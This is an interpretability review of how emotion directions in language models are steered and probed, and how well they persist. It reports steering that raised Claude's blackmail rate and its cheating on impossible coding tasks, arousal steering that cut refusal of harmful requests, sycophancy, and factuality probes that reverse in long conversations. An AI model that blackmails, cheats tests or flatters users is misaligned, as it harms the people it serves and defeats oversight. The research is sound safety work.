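| Loving | – | – | – | Up | Up when subtracted |
| Sad | – | Down | – | – | – |
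| Blissful | Up 212 points | – | – | – | – |
| Hostile | Down 303 points | – | – | – | – |

The blackmail percentages compare no steering with steering at a strength of 0.05, while the cheating percentages cover strengths from −0.1 to +0.1. A dash means the researchers don't describe a result for that pair. Only "desperate" and "calm" have results for blackmail, cheating and sycophancy, so most of the evidence about stability in Claude comes from these two vectors.

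### How consistent are "desperate" and "calm"?

The "desperate" direction increases both blackmail and cheating, and the "calm" direction reduces both. These may not be four independent findings, because the "calm" direction partly points away from desperation. But the results rule out response facilitation, the idea from the experiments on human arousal. If "desperate" only strengthened whatever the model was already inclined to do, it should have made blackmail rarer, since the unsteered model usually declined to blackmail. It should also have made cheating rarer in the list task, where the unsteered model was honest 70% of the time.

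The sign of the effect is more consistent than its size. At 0.05, "desperate" multiplied the odds of blackmail by about nine (from 22:78 to 72:28). Moving from −0.1 to +0.1 multiplied the odds of cheating by about 44, or roughly 2.6 for each step of 0.05. On the list task, a single step of 0.05 raised cheating to 100%. These figures are rough because the curves may flatten at the ends, but they give no reason to think that the same amount of steering has the same size of effect in every task.

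The two tasks are also rather similar. In both, the model is about to fail, and a dishonest shortcut would prevent the failure. A better test of the "desperate" direction would include a task where the model can cheat but nothing is at stake, or a desperate situation where only an honest action would help.

### When is a change of sign a problem?

The "calm" direction reduces cheating and increases flattery. These are different behaviours, and a stable cause can reduce one and increase another, just as coffee makes people less sleepy and more jittery. The effect of "calm" reverses between tasks only if we group both behaviours together as bad.

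A single tendency might explain both results. Perhaps "calm" makes the model less inclined to do anything drastic or confrontational. That would discourage blackmail and elaborate workarounds, but it would also make the model slower to contradict a user. This explanation is a guess made to fit the results, so it needs testing on a new case. One test would be a programming task in which the dishonest option is also the quiet one, such as not mentioning a known bug. If "calm" increased dishonesty there, its effect on cheating would have reversed, as the guess predicts. If "calm" still reduced dishonesty, it would look more like a general cause of honest coding, and we would need another explanation for the flattery.

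*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes a more sceptical possibility, that the vectors partly represent situations instead of emotions. If so, a vector's effect could reverse between tasks because of parts of the situation that the vector leaves out.

The "angry" result is a different kind of problem because the task stays the same and only the strength changes. In the first section's terms, it is a failure of invariance. The result also depends on the researchers counting blackmail but not disclosure. A model that exposes the affair to everyone hasn't committed blackmail, but it is hardly safer. The same thing happened when they subtracted "calm" at full strength. A measure that included both blackmail and disclosure might have kept rising.

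"Happy" and "sad" raise another question, because they are opposites in valence and yet both reduce blackmail. The researchers conclude that valence alone doesn't drive the behaviour. Combining it with arousal could work. Suppose that the tendency to blackmail follows the rule

$$\text{score}=2\times\text{arousal}-\text{valence}$$

and give each emotion some plausible coordinates:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Score |
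|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | −0.8 | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Happy | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Sad | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Calm | 0.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Nervous | −0.6 | 0.6 | +1.8 |

One fixed rule correctly predicts the direction of the effect for the first four. "Happy" reduces blackmail because it is pleasant, and "sad" because it is subdued. The rule also predicts that removing nervousness would reduce blackmail, but blackmail increased. Nervousness seems to add something, perhaps hesitation, that these two dimensions don't capture.

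The results for "happy" and "sad" could also have a simpler explanation. Blackmail takes planning, so almost any disturbance might make it less common. A control using random vectors of the same length would help most here, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't describe one in their main results. It matters less for "desperate", since merely disrupting planning wouldn't more than triple the rate of blackmail.

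### Steering with valence and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested valence and arousal directly, with random controls. They computed emotion vectors in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models from a large collection of labelled comments, subtracting the average activation for neutral comments. They found the combinations of those vectors that best matched each model's own ratings of 27 emotion words. This gave each model one valence axis and one arousal axis, which they used unchanged in three tests of refusal and three of sycophancy.

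Steering Llama toward higher arousal made it refuse less and agree with users more. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it refused 93.5% of the time with arousal at −0.30, 86.5% without steering and 59.5% at +0.30. On questions about politics, it agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time at −0.30, 78% without steering and 84% at +0.30. Sun and colleagues interpret both changes as greater compliance.

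On HarmBench, the model should refuse. The other two refusal tests, XSTest and OKTest, use harmless questions that a model may mistake for dangerous ones. Arousal reduced refusal on all three, which makes the model more helpful on XSTest and OKTest but more dangerous on HarmBench. It reduced refusal whether the unsteered model usually refused, as on HarmBench, or almost never did, as on XSTest (8%), so response facilitation doesn't explain this axis either.

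The largest reported effects are less trustworthy. At a steering strength of +0.45, refusal on HarmBench fell to 5%, but 29% to 71% of outputs under arousal steering at that strength were broken text, which doesn't count as refusal. Broken text stayed below 2% at strengths up to 0.20. Within that range, moving from −0.10 to +0.10 lowered refusal only from 90.0% to 82.5%. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-14B, where refusal fell from 95.5% to 67.0% across the full range with hardly any broken text, though that model needed steering strengths about seven times as large.

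Valence had a less consistent effect. On the political questions, subtracting it cut agreement from 78% to 47%. On questions about language research, subtracting valence lowered agreement from 97% to 91%, and adding it lowered agreement to 85%. The drop after adding valence is weak evidence that its effect reversed, because a model that already agrees 97% of the time has almost no room to agree more, so nearly any disturbance would lower the figure.

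Sun and colleagues also steered along nine random directions, which left refusal within 2 to 3 percentage points of its starting value. This is good evidence that the arousal effect is specific. But three of the nine directions lay in the same plane as the valence and arousal axes, and it is puzzling that these had so little effect. Any direction in that plane is a mixture of valence and arousal, so most of them should have changed refusal to some extent.

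### Do the axes beat single emotions?

Sun and colleagues argue that the two axes control behaviour more consistently than vectors for single emotions, but their comparison doesn't settle this. They added the emotion vectors when testing refusal but subtracted them when testing sycophancy, so we can't tell whether a vector that increases one would reduce the other. Their sycophancy figures also conflict. They describe disgust as the strongest single emotion, reducing sycophancy by 11 points, but their table lists larger reductions for fear and sadness, about as large as the reduction from the arousal axis.

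The refusal figures are more interesting. All six emotion vectors made Llama refuse more harmful requests.

| Vector added at 0.30 | Refusal on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Fear | 92.5% |
| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Sadness | 98.5% |

Sun and colleagues attribute this to each emotion's mixture of valence and arousal. But Llama's ratings of joy are high for both valence (0.90 out of 1) and arousal (0.87). More arousal reduced refusal, and on XSTest more valence did too, so by this explanation joy should also have reduced it.

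A likelier cause is something that all six vectors share. Each is the difference between emotional and neutral comments, so it can be split into two parts:

$$v_e=c+d_e$$

where *c* is what emotional comments have in common and *d* is specific to one emotion. If *c* increases refusal strongly enough, every vector will, whatever the emotion. The valence and arousal axes come only from the *d* parts, because the researchers subtracted the average emotion vector before finding them. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average emotion from the start, which removes *c*. A "joy" vector could therefore increase refusal under one recipe and reduce it under the other, in the same model on the same requests, without the model treating joy any differently.

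### Why would arousal affect refusal at all?

Sun and colleagues propose that steering works through particular words. In Llama, 77% of refusals contain "I can't", while helpful answers often begin with "Here". Steering along the arousal axis makes words like "I can't" less likely and words like "Here" more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from those words.

To test whether steering works through particular words, the researchers found 21 words typical of refusing or complying and froze the model's scores for them at their values for the first word of the reply. Refusal dropped from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words did not change it. The first set of words clearly affects refusal, but it is less clear whether steering works through them, because its effect grew when they were frozen. Subtracting the arousal direction at strength 0.10 raised refusal from 86.5% to 90.0%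 without freezing and from 26.0% to 44.0% with it. If the researchers recorded the frozen scores with steering on, those scores already included steering's effect on the first word, which might explain why the effect grew.

If the explanation is right, a direction's effect on a behaviour would depend on the words that usually begin that behaviour, which is a specific reason to expect context dependence. The same push might have opposite effects on a model that refuses with "I can't" and one that refuses with "Here is a safer option". This would also limit how far the results extend to blackmail or cheating, where the model decides after long reasoning and its decision doesn't depend on the first word.

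### Small models playing games

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used the most varied set of tasks. They computed vectors for six emotions in each of 23 small models from descriptions of real events that people had labelled with an emotion. They used the same vectors in seven economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an auction. Each game appeared in many stories, drawn from the strategy games *Diplomacy* and *StarCraft II* or set in ordinary workplaces.

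They measured two things. Drift is how far steering moves a decision from the unsteered one, *y⁽⁰⁾*, to the steered one, *y⁽ᵉ⁾*, as a share of the possible range *R*. Aligned drift counts the same movement as positive if it goes the way research on people would predict and negative if it goes the other way:

$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{|y^{(e)}-y^{(0)}|}{R}\right],\qquad \text{aligned drift}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\,(y^{(e)}-y^{(0)})}{R}\right]$$

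where *d* is +1 or −1 for the expected direction, or 0 if there isn't one. When the models reasoned before answering, average drift across the 23 models was about 0.26 and average aligned drift only about 0.03. If every decision were a choice between two options with a clear expectation, this would mean that steering flipped about 14.5% of decisions the expected way and 11.5% the other way.

In all 23 models, a random vector moved decisions slightly more than the emotion vectors did. The difference was always between 0.005 and 0.008, which is oddly regular. The size of the drift is therefore no evidence that emotion affects these models' decisions. Small models are probably close to undecided on many of these choices, so any push can change the decision. Lin and colleagues also report that reasoning increased the drift from emotion vectors in 18 of the models, and suggest that it amplifies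 emotional bias. But reasoning increased the drift from random vectors in 19 of them, so it may amplify any disturbance.

Aligned drift is better evidence for an effect of emotion. Random vectors scored between about 0 and 0.01, while the emotion vectors reached 0.06 or 0.07 in several models. Most of the aligned effect came from one game, in which a player accepts or rejects another's offer and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Aligned drift in that game was 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.34 in Zamba2-2.7B. The same vectors had almost no aligned effect in the auction, and the Gemma models showed almost none in any game.

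Lin and colleagues say that some models reverse human expectations in the escalation game, where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already spent. But the values they cite, −0.014 and −0.015, are hardly further from zero than those for some of the random vectors. The effect is better described as having no consistent direction, since drift in the same game was 0.42 for one of those models. This is stronger evidence against emotion directions being stable causes than a predictable reversal would be.

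The vectors may also represent their emotions poorly. To check this, the researchers steered the Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them which emotion they were feeling. Even at very high strengths, the "fear" vector made fear the top answer at no more than 7 of 88 layers, compared with 29 for anger. If a "fear" vector rarely leads a model to report fear, we can't learn much about fear from the vector's erratic effect on bidding.

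### The same push in opposite directions

The effect of steering can also depend on which way along a direction a researcher steers. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a classifier to separate joy from anger in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the resulting direction to steer the model toward joy or toward anger, with equal strength, as it wrote one sentence. Three people rated 20 sentences of each kind from 1 to 10.

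| Steered toward | Emotional tone | Coherence | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 0% |
| Anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 41% |

Tone is scored from 1 (most negative) to 10 (most positive), and the last column gives the share of recognizable words. Steering changed the tone as intended in both directions, but the joyful sentences were fluent and the angry ones were mostly garbled profanity. Both conditions used the same line through activation space, so the effect of each unit of steering can't be constant along that line.

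Choi and Weber suggest that steering toward anger pushes activations into a region the model has never encountered, or that safety training has left the model poorly equipped to express anger. They tried steering through a neutral point, which raised the share of real words from 46% to 53% but did not improve coherence. They had no unsteered sentences for comparison, so we can't tell whether joy and anger moved the model equally far from its usual tone. If it normally writes cheerful sentences, steering toward joy required a much smaller change in tone.

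Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that the same steering strength can have very different effects in different models. Jeong steered nine models of up to 3 billion parameters in scenarios such as making an aggressive text calm. A separate classifier detected the intended change of tone in 37 of 40 cases. Raising the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 made GPT-2's text only 1.7 times as hard for a language model to predict, which suggests it was still fairly coherent, but the same change made one Llama model's text 44 times as hard to predict, and Gemma-3 repeated single words. The effect could also be abrupt. In GPT-2, raising the strength of "calm" from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041.

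Jeong also compared vectors found from stories that the model writes with vectors found from passages that it reads. The stories gave more distinct vectors in all seven models where both methods were possible. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between two emotions was 0.36 for written stories and 0.67 for passages. Two emotion vectors with a cosine of 0.67 mostly overlap, so they could easily affect a task in the same way without that telling us anything about either emotion. Such overlap can't explain why "happy" and "sad" both reduce blackmail in Claude, where joy and sadness have a negative cosine.

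### Controls and realistic doses

| Study | What steering changed | Same vector in several tasks? | Random vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Preferences, blackmail, cheating, sycophancy | Yes, with an earlier snapshot for blackmail | None described in the main results |
| Sun and colleagues | Refusal and sycophancy | Yes, on six tests | Yes, with almost no effect |
| Lin and colleagues | Decisions in seven games | Yes | Yes, with as much drift as emotion vectors |
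| Choi and Weber | Tone of one sentence | No | None described |
| Jeong | Tone of short texts | In a few scenarios | None described |

In the two studies that tested random vectors on several behaviours, the vectors barely changed refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model but greatly changed close decisions in smaller models, so we can't assume that a random push has no effect. Newer work has begun to include stricter controls. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares emotion directions with fifty random ones at equal strength. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) finds that neither random vectors nor vectors perpendicular to the emotions reproduce the effect of emotion vectors, but it measures which emotion the model predicts, not how the model then behaves.

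The strength of steering matters as much as the controls, because researchers choose it and may go far beyond anything that happens in normal use. *Social Priors* (2026) measured how much the reading on a fixed direction for negative emotion in Qwen3-32B differed between a Prosocial and an Antisocial condition, then steered by up to four times that difference. The amount of money the model transferred changed by at most 13 cents. Stronger steering had larger effects, but they couldn't explain the difference in behaviour between the two conditions.

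No one has reported a comparable test for "desperate" in Claude. In a comparison of six versions of the blackmail scenario, with fifty runs each, the probe's readings were higher on versions that led to more blackmail. A researcher could measure the gap in readings between the versions with the most and the least blackmail, then add that much "desperate" to the version with the least. If blackmail barely changed, the natural variation in desperation would be too small to explain why some versions lead to more blackmail, even though steering at 0.05 can raise the rate from 22% to 72%.

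## Do the directions track a lasting state or only the passage at hand?

Someone who has just lost their job is usually still upset an hour later, even while reading a recipe. If a "desperate" direction tracked a lasting state like this, we could measure its activation once and learn about the whole conversation. But the activation could be low in one sentence and high in the next if the direction tracked only the passage the model was processing.

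Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflect the passage at hand. In their account, a direction becomes active when its emotion helps predict the next words, and it doesn't stay active between those points to track anyone's mood.

### What the readings follow

The researchers wrote eight messages whose tone differed from that of a sensible reply. In one, a user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about. The researchers took probe readings at the punctuation mark ending the message, at the colon after "Assistant" (the last token before the reply), and across the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings in the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the punctuation mark. Squaring these correlations shows that the colon readings account for about 76% of the variation in the reply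 readings, and the punctuation readings for about 35%.

Readings at the user's last token and at the colon had a correlation of only 0.11, so the emotion the probes detect seems to change as soon as the turn does. But the sample was only eight messages, and "loving" rose at the colon in all of them. Part of the 0.87 may therefore reflect how the assistant usually sounds, whatever the user has written.

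Other tests compared readings across layers. Whether a user mentions feeling an emotion or *not* feeling it, the reading on the emotion word is similar in early layers. By late layers, the reading for the negated version drops to almost zero. The late-layer gap in "terrified" readings between the two Tylenol doses, described in the first section, appears even on the user's cheerful words and is largest at the colon. The user expresses no fear, so the late layers must be responding to the danger.

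In a third prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. At the changed word, the two versions differ most in early layers. During the description of the party, early layers barely differ, but late layers still do. At the colon, the "happy" reading is much higher in the "good" version.

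The earlier sentence affects readings on later words that are the same in both versions, so the result isn't purely local. A lasting state could explain this, but the model may instead be using the earlier sentence to interpret the later one, since a party means something different when the marriage is in trouble. Putting an unrelated request, such as a unit conversion, between the two sentences would help separate these explanations.

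In longer transcripts, the readings can look like a mood. In one of the impossible programming tasks, the "desperate" reading starts low, rises with each failed attempt and drops when a workaround passes the tests. It partly returns while the model checks the result, then drops again. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that such patterns may come from the model repeatedly activating the same concept because it is relevant to each new passage.

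If the directions normally track only the passage at hand, the blackmail test put the model in an unusual condition. The researchers added the "desperate" direction throughout the run, which is closer to a lasting state than the brief peaks in an unsteered transcript. The rise in blackmail therefore shows the effect of sustained steering. They could test whether a brief peak has as much effect by steering only on the few tokens where the reading is naturally highest.

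### How attention can recall an emotion

A transformer can use an earlier emotion without keeping it active. For every token it processes, it stores two lists of numbers at each attention step, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key helps later tokens find the stored information, and the value is what they get from it. The current token *t* has a query, *q*, which the model compares with the key *k* of each token so far. The result is a set of weights that add up to 1, and the model adds the weighted values *z* to its current calculation:

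$$w_{ti}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},\qquad \text{recalled}_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_{ti}\,z_i$$

where *d* is the length of each key. Suppose a user mentions an eviction notice, and the value stored there points 3 units along the "desperate" direction. While the model works out a sum, it might give that token a weight of 0.01, which adds only 0.03 units. When it turns to what the user should do next, the weight might rise to 0.4 and add 1.2. A probe would show almost nothing during the sum, although the information was available the whole time.

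In 16 scenarios about two people with different emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. When a later sentence referred to one of them with a word like "her", the probe reading for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones. The researchers suggest attention as the likely mechanism, though probe readings alone can't confirm it.

Some newer models, called hybrids, combine attention with a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates at every token. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what each part contributes by giving hybrids an instruction, such as to answer only in French, and then removing one part's record of it. With only attention's stored keys and values, a model could name French as the requested language but still replied in English to a greeting. With only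 the recurrent state, it replied "Bonjour!" The experiment didn't involve emotions, but it suggests that hybrids could carry a lasting influence in a way that ordinary transformers do not.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a probe that would show a character's emotion at every token, even when it wasn't relevant. They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with an introduction describing one character as feeling one of 15 emotions. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each emotion, to identify the emotion from that character's lines. They held out 10% of the dialogues for testing.

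| What the character does | Accuracy (guessing = 0.067) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hides it and shows another | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story about another emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The researchers suspect that the classifier behind these figures learned quirks of the generated dialogues, so the figures may not show that the model tracks feelings a character never expresses. When they ran the classifier's directions over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognizable emotional content. A classifier with thousands of inputs can easily learn such quirks, because it can use anything that happens to differ between the 15 groups.

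The method used to make the dialogues supports this suspicion. For four of the five kinds, a model was given the real emotion before it wrote the character's lines, so the wording may contain subtle clues. For the neutral topics, the researchers used existing dialogues without emotional content and generated only the introduction. The neutral-topic figure, 0.386, is therefore the fairest of the five, and it is also by far the lowest.

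However, this accuracy is still nearly six times chance. The neutral lines shouldn't reveal the emotion, so some information from the introduction must have reached them. That information could be a faint lasting state or a trace of an emotion word a few sentences earlier. One way to tell would be to lengthen the neutral conversation and see how quickly accuracy falls. Even if accuracy stayed high, we would need steering to show that this information affects what the character does.

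Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that if there is a lasting state, it is probably either non-linear, so that no single direction captures it, or implicit in the stored keys and values. A probe on the current activation could miss it in either case.

### Emotions that a character hides

The researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion but shows another. In one, Cameron desperately needs a promotion to pay medical bills but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got it will do well. They used 100 dialogues for each of the 210 possible pairings of 15 emotions. They then computed a direction for each hidden emotion from the character's lines, using the same method as for the stories.

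These directions, which Sofroniew and colleagues call emotion deflection vectors, are active when people deny or avoid an emotion that the situation implies, rather than whenever they privately feel it. The one for anger is active on phrases like "I am not angry", and the one for desperation is active when a character insists that "it's just family stuff". The vectors for hidden positive emotions are harder to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide happiness.

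Steering results support this description. In one example, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him, and a friend offers help. In the unsteered model's output, David admits that he is afraid. With the fear deflection vector added, he replies, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Subtracting the ordinary "afraid" vector also removes the fear, but he sounds more relaxed and says he is glad the friend asked.

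The deflection vectors have very low cosine similarity with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. They overlap more with the emotions that people show instead, so anger deflection is closer to "docile" and "hurt" than to "angry". But most of each deflection vector lies outside the space of ordinary emotion vectors. When the researchers removed the part inside that space, about 80% of the vector's length remained, or about 64% of its squared length.

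In conversations with Claude, the anger deflection direction is active in replies to users who insult the assistant, but not in replies to users who report an injustice done to someone else. It also activates on some warm compliments, which the researchers can't explain. In a blackmail transcript, its activation rises as the model writes its threat in polite, professional language, while activation of the ordinary "angry" direction stays low.

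Adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors don't represent internal anger, which they would expect to increase blackmail. This evidence is fairly weak, and weaker than the denials under steering, because adding the ordinary "angry" vector increased blackmail only at low strengths.

### Do readings carry over from turn to turn?

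If readings are local, they should often change between a message and its reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which is about empathetic models, defines a measure of this called emotion drift:

$$\text{drift}=\cos(h_{\text{input}},v_e)-\cos(h_{\text{reply}},v_e)$$

where each *h* is an activation for the whole text. A calm reply to a furious user would have positive drift along the "angry" direction. That wouldn't mean the direction had become unreliable, because the emotion in the text really had changed.

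Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked probe readings over longer conversations. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 ten-turn conversations with another AI playing the user. Four probes measured how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model's replies were. To build each probe, they told the model to adopt one extreme or the other and used its answers to neutral questions.

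Average readings for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations over the ten turns, while impulsivity rose by 0.64. Readings at the start of consecutive replies had a typical correlation of 0.50. This could reflect a lasting state, but consecutive replies also share a topic and a user.

They then replaced the user's next message with a question asking the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. The correlation between the reading just before the model's answer and the reading at the start of its reply to the original message was only 0.12. When the question was about the length of the previous reply instead, the correlation was similar, at 0.15. Each kind of question moved the reading by about three standard deviations.

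One question about length can disturb the model's mood this much, so the mood isn't very persistent, at least as these probes measure it. However, being about to output a single digit is an unusual situation for a model, and the researchers removed each question before continuing the conversation. Their results therefore don't show whether the earlier readings would have returned in the next ordinary reply. They might have if the model retrieves emotions through attention.

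### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction's meaning might also change during a conversation, so that the same reading later indicates something else. That would be more serious than the cases described so far, in which only the readings changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such changes in meaning for factuality and ethics, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

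They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded its activations on both possible answers. A logistic regression then found the direction that best separated true answers from false ones. To measure the separation, they subtracted the score φ of each false answer *a⁻* from that of the true answer *a⁺*:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right]$$

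If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3, and the probe identifies the false answer as the true one.

The simplest test was a short exchange in which a user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers. By the end, the margin was negative on new questions, and a direction for ethical answers had reversed too. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The original factuality direction may always have represented the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore used examples from both ordinary prompts and opposite day to find a new factuality direction that would work in both.

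The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it makes claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written the model's side, though it hadn't. Afterwards the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general facts. The result was similar when they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies.

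Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely changed after Gemma's side of the conversation included a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that its underlying beliefs need not change.

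After the chakra conversation, the direction still separated true answers from false ones on general facts, so it hadn't reversed altogether. It may track what counts as true for the model's current role, which matches the facts in most short prompts. If so, the direction's meaning is stable and the label "factuality" is wrong. A lie detector built on it would fail whether the direction's meaning changes or only the label is wrong.

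The effect of steering also reversed. For this test, the researchers used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, that made the model more likely to say yes. It had that effect on questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to say no. In the consciousness conversation, steering had about the same effect before and after, so a direction that keeps its effect through one long conversation won't necessarily keep it through another.

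The study covers only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme. But the effect was stronger in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models than in the 4-billion one, which changed little, so we shouldn't assume that larger models are unaffected.

Directions can also diverge within a single pass through the layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B either to be honest or to lie, and compared its factuality directions in the two conditions. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite by the end. Directions for left and right changed in much the same way when the model had to answer from another person's viewpoint. A probe from the honest condition could therefore work in one layer but give the wrong answer in a later one when the model is told to lie.

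### Would emotion directions reverse too?

Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested emotion directions. The nearest parallel is the deflection vectors, which also come from characters who hide something. But these are nearly perpendicular to the ordinary emotion vectors, not opposite. That makes sense, because a false answer to a yes-or-no question has to be the opposite of the true one, while a person can hide anger behind calm, sadness or good cheer.

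An emotion reading could reverse only if the direction depended on something that usually accompanies the emotion in short stories but separates from it in a long conversation. Opposite day separated true answers from expected ones in the same way. The effect of steering could reverse only if the later layers responded differently to the same added vector as the conversation went on, which could happen even if the readings stayed accurate.

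Emotion is harder to test than factuality because it is supposed to change. Sound can't travel through a vacuum however long the conversation gets, so a reversed factuality reading is clearly a mistake. A frightened user may simply have calmed down. Researchers could get around this by ending different conversations with the same pair of messages, such as the two Tylenol doses, and comparing the "afraid" readings *r*:

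$$\text{fear margin}=r(8000\text{ mg})-r(1000\text{ mg})$$

Researchers could measure this margin with no earlier conversation, after a long role-play in which the characters enjoy danger, and after a dull conversation of the same length. The dull conversation controls for length. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that neutral padding alone changes a model's activations and makes probes transfer less well, so a smaller margin after the role-play might only reflect its length.

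If the margin turned negative only after the role-play, the next step would be to read the model's replies. Replies that still warned the user about the overdose would show that the probe had failed. If the replies treated the overdose as exciting, the probe might be correctly reflecting a changed response to danger. Adding the same amount of the "afraid" direction at the start and end of each conversation would show whether its effect on the replies had changed too.

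## Do the directions belong to a character, and do they survive a change of persona?

The factuality directions that reversed in long conversations seemed to follow the role the model was playing. A chatbot has to keep at least two roles apart in any conversation, the user and the assistant, and people often ask it to play others. It might have separate directions for the assistant's fear and the user's, or use the same direction for whoever is afraid.

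### Speaker and listener

To find out, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations between a person and an AI, with each speaker assigned an emotion at random. A sad person might be talking to an elated AI, for example. Because the pairings are random, averaging over every conversation with a sad person cancels out the AI's emotions, and averaging over every conversation with a sad AI cancels out the person's. This gives four directions for each emotion word, depending on whose emotion the researchers held fixed and whose turns they recorded.

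| | Recorded on the user's turns | Recorded on the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions were very similar to each other, and so were the two other-speaker directions. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Claude therefore seems to have one direction for sadness in whoever is talking and another for sadness in the other party, whichever of them is the assistant. Most of the experiments so far used directions from short stories, which are closer to the present-speaker directions.

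The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". This is good evidence that Claude reuses its emotion directions across characters. The researchers found no direction specific to the assistant, though they can't rule one out. The directions for the assistant's sadness and the user's could still differ slightly, since they are only "very similar", and the researchers don't report steering with that difference.

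In the first section's terms, the relations are stable, because the 171 emotions have much the same arrangement in both sets, but the recovery isn't, because the same word gives two nearly perpendicular directions depending on whose emotion it labels. The present-speaker and story probes do resemble each other, but even they aren't interchangeable. Across the twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, they agreed fairly well on average (*R²* = 0.66), but much less for "calm" and "loving". The weaker agreement on "calm" matters because it is one of the two directions with the most evidence about behaviour.

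Even if a model uses the same emotion direction for different characters, the direction may affect their behaviour differently. For example, nervousness might lead an accountant to recheck the figures but a burglar to run away.

### An "angry" vector that produces apologies

Steering Claude with the two kinds of direction produces different behaviour. When the researchers sent Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and added the present-speaker "afraid" vector, it pleaded for help. With the other-speaker "afraid" vector, it told the user "You're safe," and with the other-speaker "angry" vector, it apologized.

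These are single samples, and many barely make sense. With the other-speaker "surprised" vector, for example, Claude welcomes the user to a luxury car dealership. But the geometry supports the same interpretation for some emotions. The present-speaker directions closest to other-speaker "angry" are "sorry" and "guilty" (cosines of 0.34 to 0.36) and "docile" (0.33). Those closest to other-speaker "afraid" include "valiant" (0.27) but also "paranoid" (0.25), so the response to someone else's fear may combine protecting them with becoming afraid too.

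More generally, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (*r* = −0.47), but valence showed no such relation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may be regulating the tone of the conversation. They also note that Claude wrote the dialogues and may have written some pairings more convincingly than others, which could produce the same correlations.

An "angry" vector can therefore lead to hostility or to an apology, depending on whose anger the researcher labelled. Two studies that report steering with "anger" may be testing different things.

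### "He feels" and "I feel"

The same paper includes a small test of how the same vector affects two characters. The researchers asked either "How does he feel?" or "How do you feel?", started the answer with "He feels" or "I feel", and steered with the story vectors at strength 0.5. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely as the next word in both cases, but the sampled answers about "he" were much more emotional. With the "desperate" vector, the answer about him was that he "feels desperate and hopeless", while Claude's answer about itself was "I feel like I'm functional and responsive right now."

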